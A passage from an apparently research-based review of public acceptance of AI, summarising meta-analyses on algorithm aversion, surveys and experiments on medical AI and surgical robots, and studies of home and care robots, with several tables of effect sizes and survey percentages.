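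Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, found slightly less aversion, with an average of −0.15 across 287 results from 136 studies and about 119,000 people. They propose that people can see AI as a tool, like a calculator, and care whether it is useful, easy to use and cheap, or as an agent, like a colleague, and also care about trust and control.

The two views sometimes lead to opposite predictions. A person buying a tool wants to pay less, but a person hiring an adviser may distrust one who works for free. The table shows what Li and colleagues expected under each view and what they found. The effects are given as Cohen's d, with other features of the AI, the task and the study held constant.

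| Feature of the AI | Expected if people see a tool | Expected if people see an agent | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems more capable than humans | Raises acceptance | Raises acceptance | 0.48 |
| General-purpose, not specialised | Raises | Lowers | 0.28 |
| Costs money | Lowers | Raises | 0.37, but unstable |
| Involves the user closely | Lowers | Raises | 0.05, not reliable |
| Acts instead of advising | No prediction | Lowers | −0.34 |
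| Looks or talks like a human | No prediction | Unclear | −0.38 |

The evidence is mixed on whether people see AI as a tool or as an agent. The preference for general-purpose AI fits the tool view, while the dislike of AI that acts instead of advising fits the agent view better. The effect of cost fits the agent view, but it comes from eight results and depends largely on a few of them. Li and colleagues also didn't know how participants saw the AI, and they call for studies that measure this directly.

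Still, the AI's role also affects how acceptance varies with closeness to body and mind. People much prefer an AI that advises to one that acts on its own, so a driverless car would be at a disadvantage even if it carried no passengers. Eriksson and colleagues' respondents also reacted negatively to phrases such as "without human review".

Li and colleagues also found that people accept AI less in tasks that involve moral judgement (−0.20) or sensitive personal information, such as medical records (−0.23). The result for personal information is the nearest their analysis comes to an effect of closeness to body and mind, and it remains after accounting for capability and role. But they did not measure the need for personal treatment, which might explain the result.

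### Change over time and realistic studies

Aversion seems to be shrinking. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, the average was −0.33 before 2010, −0.47 in 2010–2014, −0.42 in 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020 on. Li and colleagues estimate a rise of about 0.02 a year, which would bring their average of −0.15 to zero in less than a decade.

Zehnle and colleagues found that the change was uneven when they separated what people think of an AI's performance from how they feel about it and what they do. Judgements of performance rose from −0.51 before 2010 to 0.02 in the 2020s, so people now rate AI's performance about as highly as that of humans. Feelings and behaviour still favoured humans, at −0.17 and −0.19. That remaining gap could matter more for uses that depend largely on feeling, such as companionship, than for sales forecasts.

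Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, pooled 943 results on how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms compared with human staff. They found that responses to chatbots and algorithms improved over time, but found no reliable trend for robots. The robot studies they included only go back to 2016, which may be too short a period to show a trend.

These trends are based on different experiments from different years, so part of the change may come from researchers choosing different tasks. Repeated national surveys avoid that problem because they use the same question each time. None of the experiments is later than 2023, the last year in Zehnle and Gelbrich's data, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. Aversion fell in the experiments while British concern about AI rose between 2022 and 2024. These findings are compatible, because people can think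 that a machine does a job as well as a person and still worry about what it will do to society.

*Not all AI is created equal* also claims that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, which would mean that laboratory results exaggerate it. The detailed figures support this only weakly. Aversion was a little smaller when participants had real money at stake (−0.16 against −0.22) and when researchers measured behaviour (−0.14 against −0.23), but a little larger in field studies (−0.25 against −0.21) and in studies that showed participants more than text (−0.26 against −0.20). Each of these differences, on its own, could be due to chance.

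The other teams' results conflict. Gelbrich and colleagues found that customers chose and bought from machines almost as readily as from people. Converted from correlations to Cohen's d, their effects on behaviour were between −0.03 and −0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that behaviour was 0.27 less favourable to AI than attitudes after accounting for other factors, and Qin and colleagues also found that appreciation was weaker in behaviour. Real settings are rare in all this work, accounting for only 7 of Li's 287 results and 21 of Zehnle's 440.

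### Whether closeness adds anything

None of these teams rated how close each use comes to body or mind, so the effect of closeness on acceptance can only be tested indirectly. The best evidence on the mind comes from an extra analysis in Qin and colleagues' supplement. Thirteen coders rated 93 situations from 1 to 6 on how much they involved emotions, a rough stand-in for closeness to the mind. Qin and colleagues then combined these ratings with the ratings of capability.

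Emotion made hardly any difference. Where AI seemed less capable, the average was −0.50 for emotional situations and −0.53 for unemotional ones. Where AI seemed more capable, it was 0.18 for emotional situations and 0.07 for unemotional ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results count against the simple version of Castelo's finding, in which feeling itself puts people off. Zehnle and colleagues' comparison of subjective tasks (−0.26) with objective ones (−0.19) also offers little support for that version.

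A need for personal treatment did make a difference, and it overlaps with closeness to the mind but is not the same thing. The coders judged whether each task needs human sensitivity or a personal approach. Psychotherapy does, but so do film recommendations, which are hardly intimate, and skin cancer diagnosis, which concerns the body.

Closeness overlaps with the need for personal treatment, so it is hard to say that closeness adds nothing. If people object to AI therapists because therapy needs a personal touch, adjusting for that need will make closeness look irrelevant, even though closeness creates the need. The closeness gradient would then hold for therapy but not as a general rule, because some distant uses also call for a personal touch and some close ones may not.

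In some intimate situations, people even prefer the machine. Gelbrich and colleagues found that chatbots did better than human staff when customers were embarrassed, for instance when buying an antifungal treatment. Their model predicts an effect size of about 0.59 in the chatbot's favour, larger than the average aversion in any of the meta-analyses. Customers seem to assume that a machine won't judge them. Robots had no such advantage, perhaps because other people may still be nearby when a customer talks to a robot in a shop.

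The evidence on the body is much thinner. Judging by their titles, at least nine of the 83 articles in Qin and colleagues' meta-analysis are about hiring, seven are about medical decisions, three are about being driven by a machine, and none is about an implant. So the meta-analysis can show how people react to a computer that gives medical advice, but not to one implanted in the body.

Coders could rate Qin's 93 situations on the six parts of closeness, and researchers could check whether those ratings improve the predictions. This would take little work, since the experiments already exist. For advice and decisions by software, closeness would probably add little once the model includes capability and personal treatment. For devices that touch, enter or control the body, there are too few experiments to guess whether closeness would improve the predictions.

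### What a robot's body stands for

Robots seem the obvious place to look for an effect of closeness to the body. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, AI scored −0.83 when the experimenters called it a robot, and between −0.17 and −0.24 when they called it an algorithm, assistant or system. Only 13 of the 440 results involved robots, but the gap is too large to put down to chance.

Valenzuela, one of Zehnle's co-authors, attributes part of the aversion to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people feel at a machine that is almost human, according to *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Esade, Valenzuela's business school. Zehnle and colleagues' own figures don't support this. AI with humanlike features scored −0.07 and AI without them −0.23, the opposite of what this explanation implies, though the difference isn't reliable. Li and colleagues found that humanlike features reduce acceptance.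 Gelbrich and colleagues found that a humanlike appearance helps robots and mostly hurts chatbots.

Qin and colleagues even found the opposite for robots as a whole, with stronger appreciation for robots than for software. Their results may differ from those of Zehnle's team because that team looked only at consumers and included few robots. Gelbrich and colleagues have the most robot results, with 264. Converted to Cohen's d, their averages are about −0.34 for robots, −0.25 for chatbots and −0.21 for algorithms, so robots do slightly worse.

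Gelbrich and colleagues also show that the gap comes from how warm and human the machines seem. Robots scored roughly −0.8 on perceived warmth, compared with −0.3 for algorithms and −0.1 for chatbots, and they also scored lower on seeming human. The three kinds of machine didn't differ reliably on competence, satisfaction, customers' intentions or their actual behavior.

Robots also compared better with humans in tasks that need quick, repetitive movement or a good sense of space, such as carrying luggage to a hotel room. They did worse when customers were trying to improve themselves, for instance by learning a new skill, perhaps because people want a sympathetic teacher when others may be watching. This suggests that the robot's body itself is not the problem, since robots did relatively well at physical work.

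A machine can have a body without coming close to the user's, like a robot that carries luggage and never touches the guest, and it can affect the inside of the user's body without having one, like software that sets a drug dose. Ye and Robert pooled 34 studies that compared robots in the same place as the participant with robots that were not physically there. They found no significant difference in how human the robots seemed, how strongly people felt they were with someone, or how engaged people were. These are impressions rather than measures of acceptance, but they give no sign that sharing a room with a robot changes much.

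In these experiments, a robot's body mostly seems to mean a visible machine in a place where people expect a warm person. That is closer to replacing a human in a relationship than to physical contact. None of the teams separated robots that touch people from robots that don't, so it is unclear whether contact contributes to the −0.83. Testing this would require the same robot to do the same job with and without touching anyone, for example by drying a patient's arm or handing the patient a towel.

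## AI in medicine: scans, diagnosis and surgery

Nearly all of medicine concerns the body, but medical AI ranges from software that writes letters to patients to robots that cut into them during surgery. If acceptance within medicine also falls as AI gets closer to the body, people should accept the letter-writing software most easily and the surgical robots least, with scan reading, diagnosis and the choice of treatment in between.

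### From paperwork to surgery

In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, Pew asked 11,004 US adults whether they would want AI used in four parts of their own medical care (Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023, *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*). Of these adults, 65% would want AI to help screen their skin for cancer, 40% would want surgical robots with AI, 31% would want AI to help decide how much pain medication they got after an operation, and 20% would want a chatbot if they needed mental health support.

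Expected benefit fits this order better than closeness to the body does. More people wanted the surgical robot, which goes inside the patient, than the pain software, which only makes a recommendation. For skin cancer, 55% thought AI would make diagnoses more accurate and 13% less accurate, but more people expected AI to worsen pain treatment (32%) than to improve it (26%).

Familiarity may also increase acceptance. Among people who had heard of AI surgical robots, 50% wanted one for their own operation, compared with 24% of those who hadn't. The gap was similar for pain treatment (47% against 27%) and smaller for skin cancer (75% against 62%). As with experience in Eriksson and colleagues' survey, causation could run in either direction.

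Two later surveys cover more of the range. Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries between February and November 2023 for *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025). About half were in radiology departments. Hospitals gave the questionnaire to any patients willing to fill it in, so the sample doesn't represent the countries' populations. The Health Foundation, a charity, surveyed 8,000 UK residents in the summer of 2025 for *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026). The table combines results from all three surveys.

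| Use | How close the AI gets to the body | Respondents | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending letters, planning staff rotas | Not at all | UK public, 2025 | 66% | 24% |
| Screening skin for cancer | Images only | US adults, 2022 | 65% | 33% |
| Analysing X-rays | Images only | Hospital patients, 2023 | 59% | 12% |
| Diagnosing cancer | Data only | Hospital patients, 2023 | 55% | 17% |
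| Choosing a medicine or treatment, with staff checking | Indirectly, through the treatment | UK public, 2025 | 50% | 35% |
| Helping to set the dose of pain medication | Indirectly, through the drug | US adults, 2022 | 31% | 67% |
| Operating with an AI surgical robot | Enters the body | US adults, 2022 | 40% | 59% |

Acceptance falls roughly from top to bottom, but the questions differ. The Americans said whether they wanted the AI for themselves, the hospital patients could give a neutral answer, and the British respondents said whether they supported a use or would be happy with it. A neutral option alone can change the results a lot. The Health Foundation found 54% in favour of AI for patient care, such as diagnosis and recommending treatment, and 33% against. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026), a survey of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026, found 37% in favour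 of AI that helps with clinical decisions and 38% against. But 23% chose "neither", so the lower support doesn't necessarily mean the public turned against medical AI between the two surveys.

Drug discovery should come near the top of the table, because it happens long before a patient takes the drug, but Pew, Busch and colleagues and King's College London all left it out. In *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, 42% of respondents were uncomfortable with AI in health care, but people were more comfortable with other uses distant from the patient, such as tracking epidemics and improving hospital workflow. Using patients' records to develop AI is more divisive. In the King's College London survey, 40% were comfortable with their NHS data being used to train AI if the data didn't identify them, and 36% were uncomfortable. Among respondents who read that the data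 could identify them, 33% were comfortable and 47% were not.

Many people also want a say over AI that does paperwork. King's College London asked whether patients should be able to opt out of four uses of AI. For a tool that writes up appointments, 59% wanted advance notice and an opt-out, almost the same as for one that reviews X-rays (58%) and slightly fewer than for one that suggests diagnoses from test results (63%).

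### Why people avoid automated care

The best-known experiments on this question, in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019), kept the care the same and changed only the provider. People were less likely to use the service when an AI provided it (study 1), and they would pay more to switch from an AI to a comparable human than the reverse (study 2). Some of the choices in the paper were real and others hypothetical.

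In studies 3A to 3C, participants rated their preference between two providers on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning no preference. The first provider was always human. The second was either another human or an AI, and it performed equally well, slightly better or much better. Longoni and colleagues found that people gave less weight to better performance when it came from an AI.

Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, pointed out that in the same results, participants still chose the AI whenever it was better. The table shows the average preference in those cases, and numbers above 4 favour the AI.

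| Type of care | AI slightly better | AI much better |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for skin cancer | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Sorting emergency cases by urgency | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Surgery to implant a pacemaker | 5.25 | 5.48 |

The disagreement is mostly about what "resistance" means. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) replied in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they had never claimed people always reject AI. They meant that being an AI counts against a provider, but that accuracy or price can make up for it. Both sides can therefore accept the data, which show that people lean towards the human at equal accuracy and that a clear advantage for the AI is enough to reverse that preference.

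Pacemaker surgery is the only one of the three services that enters the body, yet people accepted a slightly better AI there at least as readily as in skin cancer screening. The comparison is loose, because these were separate experiments and the surgical one gave complication rates instead of accuracy rates. Still, the results don't suggest that people need AI to have a bigger advantage in surgery than in screening before they accept it.

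Study 4 roughly measured the resistance. Participants chose among providers that differed in type, accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost ($20, $40 or $60), and the researchers calculated how much each feature added to or took away from a provider's appeal. The type of provider mattered most. Being an AI took away 29.8 points on average, slightly more than the 26.5 for accuracy. The effect varied widely between participants, with a standard deviation of 52.2. If individual scores follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of participants preferred the AI.

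Longoni and colleagues attribute the resistance to what they call uniqueness neglect, the worry that an AI will overlook a patient's particular characteristics and circumstances. People who saw themselves as more unique resisted AI more (study 5), and the worry statistically accounted for the link between the type of provider and people's reluctance (study 6). The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised (study 7), when the care was for somebody else (study 8), and when the AI only supported a human who made the decision (study 9).

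Closeness to the body alone can't easily explain Study 8, because the care is equally close to the body whoever receives it. People seem to accept that a machine can treat the average patient but doubt that they are average themselves. Study 9 is consistent with uniqueness neglect, since a doctor can notice what the machine missed, but it also fits other explanations. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *For Patients to Trust Medical AI, They Need to Understand It*, people also feel that they can't hold an AI accountable for its mistakes the way they can a human.

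### A doctor using AI and AI alone

Busch and colleagues asked patients to imagine an AI about as accurate as doctors and to choose who should make a diagnosis. Most (72.9%) wanted the doctor and the AI to work together, with the doctor deciding. Another 13.6% wanted them to have equal authority, and 2.5% wanted the AI to have the final word. Another 6.6% wanted a doctor without AI, and 4.4% wanted AI without a doctor.

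Some people who would rather have a doctor as well would still accept AI acting alone. In the same survey, 42.9% said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them. That question offered only the AI. The 4.4% came from a question that also offered a doctor at no extra cost, and most people chose both. King's College London found something similar in Britain, where 36% said that a professional would always have to review an AI's decisions about their care. But 23% would be comfortable without a review if the AI had proved as accurate as professionals, and 16% if it greatly reduced waiting times.

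The Health Foundation asked people about six uses of AI in the NHS, telling half of them that staff would check the results and the other half that nobody was meant to check them. Support was much lower without checks, and the gap was largest for diagnosis and treatment decisions. Because both groups were asked about the same uses, closeness to the body can't explain the difference.

Patients weigh a doctor's presence against other features of a visit. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. In the scenario, a booth photographs the rash and an AI diagnoses it. Each participant chose between two such visits six times, and the researchers randomly varied six features of the visits. The table shows how many percentage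 points each feature added to the chance that someone chose a visit.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Added chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 32.5 |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | 24.8 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | 19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 18.4 |
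| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | 11.9 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No approval | 11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No certification | 11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No certification | 7.8 |

Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most, which is true over the whole range they tested. But more than half of the gain comes from the AI going from worse than a general practitioner to as good as one. Going from there to better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points, less than adding a clinician does. If the effects simply add up, which the study didn't test, people would slightly prefer a clinician with an AI as good as a general practitioner to an AI that is better than a specialist but has no clinician.

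The scenario includes a clinician but doesn't specify their role. Some participants may have imagined a doctor who checks the diagnosis, and others someone to talk to. The difference matters in practice. In Wadley's *The algorithm will see you now*, Price, one of the co-authors, warns that clinicians won't always have the time or skill to oversee AI during each visit, or even be there.

Another experiment found a smaller advantage for doctors. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* varied what people read about a medical AI device. The odds that they intended to use it were 1.47 times as high when they read that a health professional oversaw it, 1.59 times as high when they read that it performed well, and 1.73 times as high when they read that a regulator had approved it. If half of people would use the device without such information, the share would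 rise to about 60%, 61% and 63%, respectively. The three effects are too close to rank, but regulatory approval seems able to partly substitute for a doctor's oversight.

People trust doctors less when the doctors are tired. King's College London asked respondents whether they would trust an AI or a doctor more to get the right outcome in four tasks. Half of the sample compared the AI with "a doctor" and the other half with a doctor at the end of a long and busy shift.

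| Task | Trust the doctor more | Trust the AI more | Trust the tired doctor more | Trust the AI more than the tired doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting skin cancer from photographs | 51% | 17% | 40% | 24% |
| Predicting who is most at risk of a stroke | 58% | 13% | 45% | 18% |
| Deciding the order of treatment in an emergency department | 65% | 10% | 50% | 16% |
| Providing psychological therapy | 78% | 5% | 55% | 12% |

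None of these tasks requires the AI to touch the patient, yet the share who trust the doctor more ranges from 51% to 78%. More people still trust the tired doctor than the AI in every row, but by a much smaller margin. So part of what people value in a doctor is competence, which varies from shift to shift.

Seeing a doctor use AI may reassure patients. In the King's College London survey, 8% of respondents said that a health professional had used a chatbot in a consultation with them. Of these, 54% were comfortable with it, while 24% of the other respondents said they would be. The group that had experienced this has only 171 people, and some of them may have noticed the chatbot because they were interested in it. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, focus group participants mostly said that their opinion of their doctor wouldn't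 change if the doctor used AI, and many saw it as a sign that the doctor kept up to date.

### Severe and mild illness

Busch and colleagues also asked patients how serious an illness could be before they no longer wanted AI involved. They found that 11.4% opposed it for any illness, while 88.6% accepted it for minor illnesses such as a cold, 60.7% for moderately severe ones such as appendicitis, and 34.0% for severe ones such as cancer.

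In the same survey, however, 54.6% had a positive view of certified software that diagnoses cancer, which seems to contradict this apparently steep gradient. Part of the contradiction probably comes from the answer options, which have no choice for people who accept AI for severe illness but not for mild illness, such as a patient who wants every available tool against cancer but sees no point in using AI for a cold. The severity question also leaves out whether a doctor is involved.

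Earlier American studies cited by Busch and colleagues also conflict. When Khullar and colleagues asked about AI that replaces the doctor, 31% accepted it for diagnosing cancer and 55% for diagnosis from chest X-rays. Robertson and colleagues varied the severity of the illness in a study of 2,675 patients and found no significant effect on whether people chose AI. Severity seems to matter mostly when people imagine facing the illness without a doctor. The King's College London results fit this, since 27% said they would be comfortable with unreviewed AI decisions only for minor or non-urgent conditions.

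Sick people are warier of medical AI than healthy ones. Half of the patients in very good health would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 26% of those in very poor health, a group of only 196 people. Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences with health care may make these patients more sceptical of anything new. Medical AI may also be an abstract idea to healthy people but a real prospect to sick ones, in which case surveys of the general public would overstate how willing patients are to accept it.

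People's willingness to follow a medical AI also depends on its verdict. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people were less willing to follow an AI's verdict that they needed no medical care than its verdict that something was wrong. Caution can explain this, because wrongly trusting good news could leave an illness untreated, while wrongly trusting bad news may only lead to an unnecessary doctor's visit.

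### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Many people already get health advice from AI without a doctor. In the King's College London survey, 72% had used a chatbot, and about two in five had used one for their health. A quarter of all respondents had asked one for health advice as well as contacting a general practitioner or another NHS service, and 15% had asked one instead. These figures are self-reported, but they describe behaviour, unlike most of the evidence on medical AI.

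The 15% doesn't necessarily conflict with the 4.4% of hospital patients who wanted AI to diagnose alone, because a doctor is always available in the survey question but often isn't in real life. When asked for their top three reasons for using chatbots for their health, 46% of people named convenience and 45% curiosity. 39% weren't sure their problem was serious enough for a doctor, and 25% were waiting too long for the NHS. Only 14% thought the advice would be good enough. For many of these people, the alternative to the chatbot was probably waiting or doing nothing.

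Most users were satisfied, and 59% thought chatbots had been good for their own physical health, while only 36% of the public thought they were good for people's physical health in general. Users can't easily check whether a chatbot has helped them, because they may have a missed illness and not know it yet. Among users, 76% said a chatbot had at some point encouraged them to see a professional, and 21% had decided against seeing one because of something a chatbot said. Some of those decisions will have been sensible, but the survey can't show how many.

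People might also be less averse to AI medical advice itself than to knowing it came from AI. Digital Health Insights' *MIT study finds patients trust AI medical advice more than doctors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 300 people read medical advice without knowing its source. They rated the AI's answers as more trustworthy, valid and satisfying than the doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. So the aversion in other studies can't come only from the quality of the advice. People's approval of a chatbot's advice is also poor evidence that the advice is right.

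A group can also use AI widely and still oppose it in medicine. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, 88% had used a chatbot, but 49% opposed AI in clinical decisions, the highest share of any age group. Yet they were the least likely to say that a professional must always review the AI's decisions (21%, against 47% of people aged 65 and over). Young people's objections to AI in the NHS therefore don't seem to be mainly about the lack of a doctor.

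### Contact with the body or a missing doctor

The medical evidence suggests that acceptance depends more on whether a doctor is in charge than on how close the AI gets to the body. Removing the doctor lowers support even when the task stays the same, and trust varies widely among tasks that involve no physical contact. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies and found a similar preference in other fields for AI that assists people over AI that replaces them.

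Surgery is the main reason to think that physical contact still affects acceptance. The Health Foundation found that just over four in ten people would be happy to have robot-assisted surgery, a share that stayed about the same from 2023 to 2025. That is less than the 50% who would be happy for AI to choose their treatment if staff checked the choice, even though a surgeon normally controls the robot. The lower figure could reflect a dislike of machines inside the body, the danger of any operation, or a mistaken belief that the robot works alone. The very low rating for robot surgery in Eriksson and colleagues' study can't settle this, because their survey item also left out the doctor.

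Patients may want a doctor involved to catch mistakes, take responsibility or treat them as a person, and there is evidence for all three reasons. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% thought the doctor should be responsible for decisions involving AI and 9% disagreed, while 93% thought it important to be treated as a person. In the King's College London survey, if an AI missed a problem on a scan, 34% would hold the professional who used it most responsible, 24% the hospital and 6% the company that developed it. If an approved AI disagreed with their doctor, 55% would want a second doctor to review the diagnosis, and 7% would follow the AI if evidence showed it was more accurate in such cases.

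Most of these studies can't show which of a doctor's roles matters most, because they compare having a doctor involved with having none. The distinction will matter more as AI becomes more accurate, because doctors will be needed less to catch mistakes but just as much to take responsibility and listen.

*From Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 protocol, describes a planned experiment in which Romanian adults will judge facial reconstruction surgery as the AI's role grows step by step. The results should show how far acceptance falls as the surgeon's role shrinks, but not how physical contact with the body affects acceptance, because every version involves an operation on the face. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to vary both, for example by having the AI either plan an operation or carry it out, with and without a surgeon in charge.

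## Robots in the home: chores and care

In a hospital, most people want a doctor in charge of the AI. At home there is usually no professional, and people without a robot do the job themselves, ask a relative or leave it undone. One home robot could in principle scrub the bath, cook dinner, walk the dog, help an elderly parent dress and mind a child. If acceptance falls as AI gets closer to body and mind, people should like each of these uses less than the one before.

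### Chores people would hand over

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *BEHAVIOR-1K*, a set of 1,000 simulated everyday activities for testing robots, and chose most of the activities by asking people what they wanted robots to do. They collected activities from time-use surveys, in which people record how they spend their days, and from the how-to website WikiHow. They asked 1,461 Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, to "rate how much you want a robot to do this activity for you" on a scale from 1 to 10. Each of the 2,090 activities got 50 ratings.

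The eight activities people most wanted a robot to do were all cleaning, such as washing the floor, cleaning the toilet and cleaning up after a wild party. The eight they least wanted a robot to do included opening presents, playing squash, throwing darts and buying a ring. The average score was 5.16, but personal averages ranged from 1.9 to 9.3, so some people wanted a robot for almost nothing and others for nearly everything.

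This survey can't test the gradient directly because Li, Zhang and colleagues first removed activities involving other people or live animals, which their simulator couldn't handle. It therefore doesn't cover tasks like dressing a parent or minding a child. Two of the remaining activities came close to involving another person, and both ranked in the bottom eight: balayage, a way of colouring hair by hand, and mixing baby cereal. Mixing cereal is easy and doesn't require touching anyone, so people were probably put off because it was for a baby.

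In *Why Automate This?*, Ray, Pang and colleagues looked for the reasons behind the ratings. They sorted the activities into the categories of the American Time Use Survey, an official survey that also asks some people how they felt during their activities. The table shows seven of the 20 household categories, with 1 as the highest rank.

| Category | Wish for a robot to do it | Time people spend on it | Happiness while doing it |
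|---|---|---|---|
| Exterior cleaning | 1 | 10 | 17 |
| Kitchen and food clean-up | 2 | 5 | 18 |
| Interior cleaning | 3 | 2 | 16 |
| Lawn, garden and houseplants | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Laundry | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| Pet care | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| Food and drink preparation | 20 | 1 | 8 |

Cooking takes more time than any other household chore, yet people want a robot for it least. Across all activities, including those outside housework, time spent had almost no correlation with the wish for a robot (0.03). People tended to want robots more for activities associated with less happiness (−0.36) and more pain (0.30). These correlations are moderate, and the ratings of feelings and robots came from different people. Pet care ranked low even though the survey had excluded activities with live animals and kept chores such as cleaning a litter box.

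These results suggest that people may refuse a robot simply because they like doing some things themselves, which has nothing to do with closeness. A parent might turn down a robot babysitter because they enjoy looking after their child, whatever they think a robot would do to the child. When ranking chores to hand over, men put laundry and sewing higher than women did, and women put repairs and gardening higher than men did. Each group was keener to hand over the work it does less of.

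### Chores experts expect robots to do

Whether people want a robot to do a chore is a separate question from whether robots will be able to do it. Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues asked 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan how much of the time spent on 17 kinds of housework and care could be automated within ten years (*The future(s) of unpaid work*, 2023). The average answer was 39%. The experts put grocery shopping highest and childcare lowest, according to Scimex's *AI could help us cut down 39% of our chores* (2023).

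In forecasts of housework automation, British men were more optimistic than British women, while Japanese men were more pessimistic than Japanese women. Lehdonvirta and colleagues trace the Japanese men's pessimism to the unequal division of work in Japanese households. Men who do little housework may misjudge how hard it is to automate.

Experts and the public both rate robot childcare poorly. Experts may think that minding a child is too difficult for a machine, while parents may not want a machine to do it even if it could. A low rating doesn't necessarily show reluctance, because the person may only doubt that the robot would do the job well. A fair test of reluctance would tell people to assume that the robot is competent.

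### Robots at work, in surgery and in care

The Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, covers the caring tasks that BEHAVIOR-1K left out. Its first survey on robots was TNS Opinion & Social's *Public Attitudes towards Robots* (2012). According to Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012*, respondents could tolerate a robot that helped them at work, but were very uncomfortable with one that looked after their children or elderly parents, or even walked their dog. 60% wanted to ban robots from caring for children, elderly people and disabled people, while only 27% objected to them in health care.

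*Are robots becoming unpopular?* (Gnambs and Appel) compares the surveys of 2012, 2014 and 2017, which together include 80,396 people in 27 countries. The table shows average comfort on a scale from 0 (totally uncomfortable) to 9 (totally comfortable). None of the repeated questions were about childcare.

| Task | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping the respondent at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
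| Services and companionship for elderly and infirm people | – | 3.44 | 3.34 |
| Operating on the respondent | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Driving the respondent in a driverless car | – | 2.71 | 2.87 |

Acceptance falls only roughly in line with how close a task gets to body and mind. Help at work, the most distant task, scores highest. But surgery, which enters the body, scores almost the same as care for elderly people, and both score higher than the car.

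Comfort with robots at work fell by 0.30 standard deviations in five years, nearly all of it after 2014, while comfort with robotic elderly care, robotic surgery and driverless cars hardly changed. This roughly halved the gap in comfort between robots at work and robots in elderly care. Gnambs and Appel suggest that people see the benefits of a technology while it is remote and the drawbacks as it gets near. This could explain the fall for work, where many Europeans feared for their jobs, but not the slight rise for surgery and cars.

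Countries with more elderly people were more favourable to robotic assistance. Among individuals, however, older people, who may soon need robots that care for the elderly, were slightly less comfortable with them than younger people (a correlation of −0.18 in 2017).

Wording makes a large difference here too. In a 2013 survey by Sciencewise, a British programme, 90% of people were uncomfortable with the idea of robots caring for children or elderly parents. In a later study, 49% wanted robots to help take care of elderly and disabled people. Robohub's *New survey on public attitudes towards robots* compares the two results but warns that such comparisons are very rough. Part of the difference may come from the word "help", which leaves room for a human carer.

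### A voice on a device and a robot in the room

For *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 200 American adults in April 2026. They asked participants to imagine AI agents that notice and respond to how people feel and behave, and that do their job at least as well as an average human. Each participant rated twelve scenarios, which combined four situations with three kinds of agent: a chatbot, a robot that acts on its own, and a robot that a person operates from a distance.

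The table shows how willing people were to seek out each service for themselves, from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral.

| Situation | Chatbot | Autonomous robot | Remotely operated robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts you when your elderly parent falls at home | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Gives you directions when you look confused in a hospital | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Monitors your emotions in hospital and alerts staff to distress | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
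| Suggests a break when work at home overwhelms you | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Giving the agent a body lowered willingness by about 0.04 on average, and putting a remote operator in control lowered it by nearly as much again. The task made a bigger difference. Averaged over the three kinds of agent, willingness was 0.19 higher for the fall alert than for the suggestion to take a break. The small effect of the body fits the experiments that compare humans with machines, where a robot's body also seems to matter little.

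People liked the fall alert best, even though it involves the most vulnerable person in the study. They may accept a machine that monitors a frail parent more easily than one that cares for the parent, since the alert brings a human to help. But the four situations differ in several ways at once, and none of the robots touches anybody, so the study can't show how people would react to a robot that lifts the parent off the floor.

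In every scenario, people were more glad that the service existed for others than willing to seek it out themselves, by 0.20 on average. Some may not need it. Most people (72.5%) had never used a robot, so they had little experience to base their answers on.

### Cameras and remote operators

Mathur and colleagues also asked participants what they would let a socially intelligent robot record and store at home. The table shows the percentage of all 200 participants who would allow each kind of recording. "In use" means only while somebody is interacting with the robot.

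| Robot and storage | Speech, always | Speech, in use | Video, always | Video, in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, data stored at home | 23% | 76.5% | 19% | 63% |
| Autonomous, data stored in the cloud | 9% | 68.5% | 6% | 46% |
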